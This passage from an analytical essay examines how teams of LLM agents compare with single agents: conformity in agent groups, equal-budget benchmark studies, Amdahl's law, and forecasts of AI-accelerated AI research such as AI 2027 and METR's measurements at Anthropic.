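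For most models $\beta$ fell as the group grew, so each model had a largest group size at which its agents could still agree. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000. The researchers ran a full group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may have higher limits, since more capable models generally agreed in larger groups.

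*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and found the same law. Agents followed a three-to-one majority in groups of any size, but in large groups they had trouble telling which side was slightly ahead. A large group's failure to agree therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its agents are judging more independently.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement supports an answer only if it is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Here the agents agreed even though neither option was right, so their agreement was not evidence for the option they chose. When a question does have a right answer, the useful evidence is in the answers agents give before they see anyone else's. If 26 of 50 agents start with one answer and the other 24 then join them, the final vote is 50 to 0, but the evidence is still 26 to 24. That evidence is even weaker if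 the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes.

A group can settle on an answer that its members would not normally choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. On a question about gender, groups of fifty Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always ended up on the same side. When 90% started on the other side, nearly every group stayed there. In one run, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion made a group of fifty switch sides, and the group did not switch back after those agents left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups of the same model ended up favoring renewable energy from any starting split. The outcome depends on how strong the model's own preference is compared with its tendency to follow the majority.

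These experiments asked for opinions or arbitrary choices, but agents might resist a majority when they have facts against it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and could discuss the choice before voting. The facts shared by all four agents favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36% of the time.

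Copies of a model can also agree without any contact. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". All the models Anthropic tested could explain that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they didn't act on this unless prompted.

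## One agent against several on the same budget

In most comparisons that favor teams, including the one behind Anthropic's 90.2% gain on research questions, the team had more computation than the single agent. A few experimenters have tried to match the budgets and change only how the agents work together.

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Google and MIT. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried 180 combinations of test, model and organization. An extended version covering 260 combinations appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

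### Five ways to organize the agents

The experiment compares a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three workers. In an independent team, the agents have no contact, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. In an orchestrated team, an orchestrator assigns work to the others and combines the results, for up to five rounds. In a debating team, the agents discuss the task for three rounds and have no leader. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message one another. (Kim and colleagues call the orchestrated and debating teams "centralized" and "decentralized".)

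The nine models ranged from small ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the arrangements had the same tools and task instructions, and each attempt had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens across all its agents. The table shows the single agent's average score on each test and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
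|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | orchestrated, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | debating, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | debating, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | orchestrated, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
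| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

On the financial questions, the orchestrated teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did much worse than one agent. The average change across all the tests and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each had only 20 tasks and the margin of error for one model in one arrangement is about 20 percentage points either way. The hybrid teams' loss on SWE-bench Verified was only about one point, from 52.2% to 51.1%. That is far smaller than the loss Khatua and colleagues measured in programming when each of two agents knew only its own half of the job.

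### A merger and a diorite wall

Kim and colleagues looked at the traces to see why the results for financial research and Minecraft were so different. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at the companies' filings with the securities regulator, and then followed one lead after another without researching the question broadly enough. In the orchestrated team, one agent took the news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third assessed how the merger would affect operations. None of them needed the others' findings to begin, and the orchestrator combined the three reports.

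In a PlanCraft task, an agent might have to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe (six blocks in two rows of three), moves the blocks into the crafting grid and makes the wall. In the orchestrated team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had much to do. The messages between them used up tokens that the single agent could use for crafting.

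The two tests are about equally complex by the study's own measure, at 0.41 for financial research and 0.42 for PlanCraft on a scale from 0 to 1. But the financial questions divide into parts that agents can work on at the same time, while each step in crafting depends on the one before.

### What coordination costs

The experimenters counted turns, in each of which an agent reasons and responds. If a single agent takes $T_1$ turns and a team takes $T$, the team's overhead is

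$$\frac{T-T_1}{T_1}$$

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns | Overhead | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Debating | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrated | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

With a budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent that takes 7.2 turns has about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team that takes 44.3 turns has about 110. Kim and colleagues think this is why teams do badly on tasks like crafting, where each agent needs most of its tokens just to keep track of the situation.

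The budgets may not have been equal, though. The published settings allow a single agent up to 10 rounds of reasoning and tool use, while the three workers in an orchestrated team could have a total of 45. The study also reports 67.7 successes per unit of tokens for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated teams. Since both solved about the same share of tasks, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens by this count. If so, the teams' losses are even stronger evidence against them, because they had more resources. But their gain on financial questions is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the extra searches.

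Turns also grew faster than the team. The fitted curve for $n$ agents is

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

which predicts 157 turns for ten agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget the agents have too few tokens left to reason well once there are more than three or four of them. Their own trial with up to nine agents doesn't quite bear this out, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The curve also averages over very different kinds of team. Cursor's workers, who never message one another, would have no reason to follow it.

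### Errors in the traces and in the answers

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post for Google Research, Kim and Liu (2026) report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. They can't be multiples of the number of wrong answers, because a single agent already fails on 53% of the tasks and seventeen times that would be more than all of them.

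For final results, the study divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's and reports ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.18 for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for orchestrated ones. When the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect on the scores.

An orchestrator can still catch some mistakes. Orchestrated teams lost track of an earlier fact 8.3% of the time, compared with 16 to 25% for single agents. But extra channels of communication also introduce errors. The error rate from misread messages and conflicting assignments was 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in orchestrated ones.

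The independent teams did badly partly because nobody chose among their answers, so these scores are weak evidence of how well teams do when they vote or have a good verifier.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that teams rarely helped when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since an agent that solves 80% of a test leaves little room for improvement, while the team has to pay for coordination on every task. The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 scores. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

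$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when $z$ exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in fifteen of sixteen cases. GPT-5 nano repaired 5% of the software faults alone and up to 35% in a team, while Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70% alone and at most 55% in a team. The exception seems to be GPT-5, which repaired 65% alone and 70% in a debating team.

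This count apparently treats teams as helpful if at least one of the four kinds of team beat the single agent. That is generous with only 20 tasks, because the best of four scores will often be high by luck. If we average the four kinds instead, three of the six models below the threshold on Terminal-Bench did worse in teams than alone.

The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the number of scores implies. Scores on the same test tend to be similar, so 260 scores from six tests contain much less information than 260 independent ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$). One term that remained significant shows only that scores are generally higher on tests where a single agent does well. Another significant term suggests that the structures that amplify errors most also lose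 the most where the single agent is already good. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Their claim that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools also lacked statistical support ($p = 0.205$). The debating teams beat the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while orchestrated teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, which has two. Both results also contradict the threshold, since the single agent scored 62.9% on Workbench and 34.4% on Terminal-Bench.

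The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in held-out scores ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction. Kim and Liu reported an $R^2$ of 0.513 when the study covered only four tests, so the equation fitted less well after the researchers added two more.

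It picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-back cases, which is useful for someone whose task resembles one of the six tests. It did worse with newer models, wrongly predicting that a hybrid team would be best on BrowseComp-Plus for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On this web research test, the best team still raised the scores of all three of these more capable models, from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash.

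In a side experiment on the same test, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. This complicates the earlier evidence that the orchestrator's ability matters most, though the differences were only two to five points on 100 questions and could be luck.

### Equal numbers of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They limited thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and didn't count the prompt or the answer. The agents had no tools and were given "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on a series of facts (for example, "Where was the director of the film based on this novel born?").

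The single agent could use the whole budget in one go, while each of the five kinds of team had to divide it among its members. In a team with four roles and a budget of 1,000 tokens, each worker gets 250. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a final agent writes the answer. The table shows averages for the single agent and three of the teams, taken over four models and two sets of questions.

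| Thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Sequential team | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The models can't reason usefully in 100 tokens, so the top row is of little use for comparing one agent with a team. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads every team. At 10,000 it is still ahead, but its lead over the debate is less than a point. A large budget is enough for each debater to think the question through, and the single agent hardly benefits from the extra tokens.

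Even these budgets were only upper limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash often stopped thinking long before it reached its limit. With a budget of 1,000, a sequential team typically produced about twice as much visible thinking as the single agent, because each new call to the model started a new line of thought. The extra thinking should have helped the team. Asking the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering often helped the Gemini models, but not the others.

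The single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and the sequential team were both right on 265 of the 1,175 harder questions. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed but also took it further from the question. In 23 of the cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

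### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that

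$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

For example, anyone who has all the merchant's letters can write the workers' tables and merge them as the orchestrator would, and so can do at least as well as the orchestrator.

The theorem compares the best possible use of each source, and a language model may fall far short of it. Someone with all the letters could do worse than the orchestrator by losing track halfway through. The argument also assumes that the team has no information the single agent lacks. Workers who each search the web may find documents that a single agent on the same budget would never open.

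Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the single agent has trouble using its context. They damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received and gave both the single agent and the sequential team 1,000 thinking tokens. With 30% of the text replaced by random words, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. Replacing words with blanks had a similar effect. When they instead deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept its lead or regained it. A team seems to help most when the text is actively misleading, perhaps because working in separate steps filters out some of the nonsense, but few real documents are that badly damaged.

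*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a 2026 workshop paper, reaches a conclusion more favorable to multiple agents. With equal computation, debate beat a vote among answers from separate attempts by 1.3 percentage points, and a method in which some agents combine the answers of others beat it by 2.7. These gains are over a vote, not over one agent that thinks for longer, so they don't contradict Tran and Kiela. The result is useful to someone who has already decided to run many attempts.

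### Adding agents one at a time

If coordinating a few agents uses too much of the budget, a larger team should do even worse. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the answer. Two agents produced six messages and read earlier messages a total of 15 times, while eight agents produced 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times. The larger teams therefore had a much bigger token budget, so a lack of tokens can't explain any decline in their scores.

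Teams of small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as agents were added. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose at first and then fell. The traces from a question about Aristotle show one way this can happen. Teams of two or three agents kept to the point, but agents in teams of four or five spent more of their messages apologizing to and praising one another, and some confused weakness of will with a different Greek concept.

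Longer conversations might confuse a model regardless of how many agents take part, so Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

These percentages come from only 17 questions per subject, which each team answered three times, so the scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. A rise and fall this small could easily be chance, though the same general pattern appeared with other subjects and with a different discussion format. The models are also old, and no agent in these teams had a separate task. The study is reasonable evidence against putting more and more copies of a model into one conversation, but we can't learn much from it about teams that divide the work.

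### When many agents are the better buy

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) work out mathematically when many agents outperform one on the same budget. In their main model, all the agents answer the same yes-or-no question. An agent's lead is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has a lead of 0.1. The agents vote in groups of $b$, the groups' results go into a second layer of votes, and so on until one answer remains.

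A vote among three independent agents multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. With a 55% chance each, the majority is right 57.5% of the time, which is a lead of 0.15. Shared errors and unclear messages reduce the multiplier. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, $\gamma$ is the share of the lead that survives a message, and $g$ is the multiplier for independent agents, each layer multiplies a small lead by

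$$\alpha = \gamma\,[\rho + (1-\rho)\,g]$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the lead grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If it is 1 or less, the lead shrinks, and a large enough team does no better than guessing. For groups of three, a correlation of 0.5 and messages that preserve 80% of the lead give an $\alpha$ of exactly 1.

But the tokens could also have gone to a single agent. Suppose that agent's lead grows in proportion to $x^\beta$ when it has a budget of $x$. The lead of a team of $N$ agents grows roughly as $N^s$, where

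$$s = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log b}$$

If the lead is small and the budget is large enough to cover the messages, the team outperforms the single agent when $s > \beta$. For groups of three, this means that adding a layer must raise the lead more than tripling a single agent's tokens would. Suppose tripling the tokens raises the lead by 20%. Three independent agents raise it by 50%, so the team does better. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models, and messages that preserve 90% of the lead, the team's gain is only 17%, and the single agent does better. The tokens used for messages put the team slightly further behind.

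Layers help only if something prevents one agent from reading everything. Liu and colleagues prove this with the same reasoning as Tran and Kiela: an agent that sees all the workers' reports can do at least as well as one that sees only summaries. The usual obstacle is the context window. If reports average 2,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 can hold at most a hundred, and a larger team needs a layer of intermediate agents, like Cursor's subplanners. Passing results along does harm in itself. If each message preserves 90% of the lead, only 59% is left after five handoffs.

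The theory is simple to use in practice because a developer can estimate $\beta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ from small trials before paying for a large team. But so far Liu and colleagues have checked it only in simulations that share its assumptions. It also describes agents that all answer the same question, so it can't predict the gain from splitting work on a merger into news, filings and operations.

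### Longer projects and shorter deadlines

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the tasks are too short. A single agent in the study by Kim and colleagues finished in about seven turns, with a budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 400,000 times as many tokens. People mostly build large teams for projects that don't fit into one context window, and a seven-turn task seldom comes near that limit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests include no long-running projects.

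This reply is consistent with both theoretical arguments, which favor the single agent only while it can take in everything it needs. But a single agent can clear a full context window and continue, so filling the window doesn't by itself make a team the better choice. A fair test, with equal budgets and a project the size of a browser or a compiler, would probably cost thousands of dollars and take a very long time.

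That waiting time is a reason to use a team. A comparison on equal token budgets leaves out speed, but buyers often care whether an answer takes an hour or a month. Bun's developers, for example, would hardly have waited almost two years for a single agent just to save tokens.

Using several agents saves less time on short tasks. Kim and colleagues report that delays grew with the number of agents, because each round of messages takes time. Three agents can't save time on a diorite wall that one agent makes in three steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that, for users who need a quick answer to a harder question, several agents pursue different approaches at once and the poor ones be dropped, which uses more computation but may take less time.

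## How much faster a larger team gets research done

Buyers who use a team mainly to save time need to know how much time each extra agent saves. Ten agents are seldom ten times as fast as one, and a thousand may be hardly faster than a hundred. People who forecast AI progress face the same question on a larger scale when they estimate how fast thousands of copies of a model could do AI research.

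### The part that one agent has to do

Suppose a research project takes one agent 100 hours. Five of those hours go into choosing the question and drawing the conclusion, which only one agent can do, and the other 95 go into separate pieces of work that any number of agents can share. Ten agents then need 5 + 95/10 = 14.5 hours, a hundred need about 6, and a thousand need 5.1. No team can finish in less than 5 hours, so none can be more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

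In general, if a share $f$ of the work can run in parallel, $N$ agents need $(1-f) + f/N$ of the time that one agent needs. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+\frac{f}{N}}$$

With $f = 0.95$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this comes to 19.6. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and programmers call the formula Amdahl's law.

In the example, a hundred agents are already 17 times as fast as one, so adding nine hundred more helps very little. Finding a way to split half of the five hours of work among the agents would help more, because a hundred agents would then be 29 times as fast as one. Carlini's test program did something similar for the C compiler by giving each agent a different part of the Linux kernel.

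The law is also optimistic, since it assumes that the agents divide the work evenly and spend no time on coordination.

### Two researchers with the same idea

Amdahl's law treats every agent's work as useful, but researchers often duplicate one another's discoveries or follow the same dead end. Economists who study growth allow for this by counting $N$ researchers as $N^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and at $\lambda = 0$ the extra researchers add nothing. A thousand researchers count as 16 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and as 126 at $\lambda = 0.7$, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of $\lambda$.

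It is hard to estimate $\lambda$ from history. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the stock of ideas $A$ grows each year by an amount proportional to $N^\lambda A^\varphi$. The exponent $\varphi$ (phi) describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, the stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate

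$$g = \frac{\lambda\, n}{1-\varphi}$$

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and the stock of ideas by 2%, $\lambda = 0.4$ with $\varphi = 0.2$ fits as well as $\lambda = 0.7$ with $\varphi = -0.4$. Economists can't distinguish between these pairs using long-run growth rates alone. They need cases in which research staffs grew at different speeds, or they assume a value for $\lambda$ and calculate $\varphi$ from it.

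Even a good estimate for people might not apply to copies of a model. Copies could do worse because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But they could also do better, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first, while a company that hires a thousand more researchers usually has to accept less talented ones. Copies can also be more thorough than people in looking up what the others have done, for example in a shared log of tasks like Sarkar's.

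We can work out rough values of $\lambda$ for some of the teams in earlier sections. Cursor's first twenty agents, with the output of two or three, had a $\lambda$ of about 0.3. Anthropic's team of ten Opus 5 agents was 5.9 times as fast as one agent at web research, which gives 0.77. Carlini's sixteen agents had a $\lambda$ of practically zero while they were all fixing the same bug. The exponent evidently depends on the task and the organization at least as much as on the model. (The two proofs of Fermat's theorem differed in too many other ways to give a value.)

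We also can't predict much about a large team from a small team's result. The team that was 5.9 times as fast as one agent fits a constant $\lambda$ of 0.77, but it also fits Amdahl's law if 92% of its work could run in parallel. A thousand agents would be about 200 times as fast as one with that constant $\lambda$, but 13 times as fast under Amdahl's law.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

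Running more copies is only one way to get more thinking done. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

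Bostrom thought a collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately. His examples included designing a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants. The formalization of Fermat's theorem fits this description almost perfectly, since the lemmas were separate and Lean checked each one. But he believed a loosely connected collective of any size might be unable to directly solve some problems that a mind of higher quality could. It would have to solve them indirectly, for example by first working out how to build a smarter mind. He also thought a collective might eventually turn into a single mind as its members became more closely connected.

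Unlike a larger team, one agent that works ten times as fast has no messages from teammates to read and no merge conflicts to resolve. It also gets through steps that must be done in order sooner, while a team can't speed these up by dividing them among its members. Experiments still take just as long to run, so the faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for them.

### How *AI 2027* counts copies

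*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the arithmetic behind it. One milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, a system that can do the best human researcher's job 30 times as fast and run in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. The forecast estimates in steps how much faster such a system would improve AI software, with the chips held fixed.

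| Step | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many of them | × 3 (range 1.5 to 6) |
| All are as good as the company's best researcher | × 2.5 (range 1.25 to 5) |
| They are mostly copies of one another | × 0.28 to 0.95 |
| Total | × 26 (range 8 to 139) |

Thirty times as many researchers make research only three times as fast, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.32, or 0.12 to 0.53 over the whole range. This is lower than the economists' exponent would be because it also accounts for the shortage of chips for experiments. If the extra copies contributed nothing, the total speed-up would still be about 9 times, so most of it comes from speed and quality.

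Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that these numbers are guesses. They arrived at the factor of three by brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping the useless ones early. They call the penalty for copies a wild guess. When they instead listed every way such a system could help and multiplied the effects, they got 417, which they rejected as too high.

A third method gave 24. It started from another group's survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, who estimated the effect of giving everyone 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted upwards. When the same people estimated each benefit separately, the products of their estimates averaged 14. People seem to give higher totals when they multiply separate estimates, as the table does.

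For 2027, the forecast assumes that the leading company could run 200,000 copies on 5% of its chips. It counts every four copies as one faster agent, which gives 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans. By November 2027, the scenario has 400,000 copies of a later system forming "a near-perfect hive mind" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). Today's agents are far from that and often fail to do what they have just promised one another.

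### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time on experiments, in which they train models on expensive chips. Agents can write the code for an experiment faster, but the training run takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this when they assume that an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, makes coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster.

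The factor of 7 in the table also allows for scarce chips, but that allowance rests entirely on a very small poll and an adjustment by judgment. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their present computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, whose research needs more computing power. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power, and multiplying that by 30 gives about 7.

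Some critics think the bottleneck is much tighter. One argument, based on Amdahl's law, is that if a task that takes 10% of researchers' time can't go any faster, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if the researchers keep doing the same work. An AI that is no faster at running experiments but much better at choosing them could more than double the rate of progress, even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time.

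The reply is correct, but it depends on better judgment, not more copies. Their other evidence has the same limitation. They surveyed eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. This estimate supports the case for quality, in Bostrom's sense.

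Another reply, from the discussion of the LessWrong essay *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, is that a superhuman AI researcher must by definition be able to do everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve their models. That would leave no tasks for people to do slowly. But tasks that are hard to automate would still be a bottleneck, because they would delay the arrival of such an AI instead of limiting the speed-up afterwards. Training runs would take time in either case.

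Researchers also disagree about what happens as the easy discoveries run out. Let $r$ be the number of times the value of the AIs' work doubles whenever total research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement helps bring the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast implies an $r$ of about 4. They report that the researcher Tom Davidson estimated it at 2 in 2022 and at 1.2 more recently. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that $r$ is probably near or below 1, or soon would be, when the need for data and experiments is included. They also argue that software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended.

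### The speed-up at Anthropic

In late 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave forecasters a measurement to work from. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,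 so outsiders can't check how strong the case against a bottleneck is.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in labor, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so the software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Software in turn depends on both labor $L$ and the computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

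$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto L^{1/2}\, C^{1/2}$$

With $C$ fixed, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, though both numbers are rough.

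Cotra warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. She thinks it is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and that Anthropic probably could not have got the same effect by hiring any number of people. If labor grows as the number of workers to the power $\lambda$, a company that wanted ten times the labor just by adding people would need 27 equally able workers in place of each researcher at $\lambda = 0.7$, and 316 at $\lambda = 0.4$.

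In the same model, scarce experiments limit how much a large team speeds up research. A thousand copies would make software progress 4 times as fast if they count as 16 researchers, and 11 times as fast if they count as 126. These estimates may be too high, because the model assumes that extra labor can always make up for a lack of experiments to some degree. If there is a point where it can't, adding more copies stops helping. The copies also take up chips that could have run experiments.

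The AI Futures Project's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than *AI 2027* had, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups before then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), interpret METR's later findings to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

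The update starts from this measured speed-up rather than a number of copies. It now defines the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world and no AI. One of the simpler forecasts extends the recent improvement in the models' research judgment in a straight line and reaches this point by the end of 2027. Others give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, has a median of February 2027, partly because it also assumes automation will speed up progress further. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

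These forecasts don't require a guess at $\lambda$ for the present, because the measurement already includes whatever agents and researchers achieve together. They still depend on the trend continuing while experiments become relatively scarcer. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck supports this for a year at most.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on single tasks instead of overall progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results from November. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. Success also varied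 by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents fail limit how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks, agents finish 46% of them instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes about 1.9 times as fast, however many agents there are. Adding agents would raise the 46% only if repeated attempts at the failed tasks sometimes succeeded and a verifier could identify the successes.

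Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, and more researchers were using four or more agents at once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, even then. The researcher in effect orchestrates a small team and has limited attention to give it. If each agent needs ten minutes of guidance an hour, one person can keep six busy.

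We can't tell from any of these figures whether several agents did a task better or faster than one would have. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

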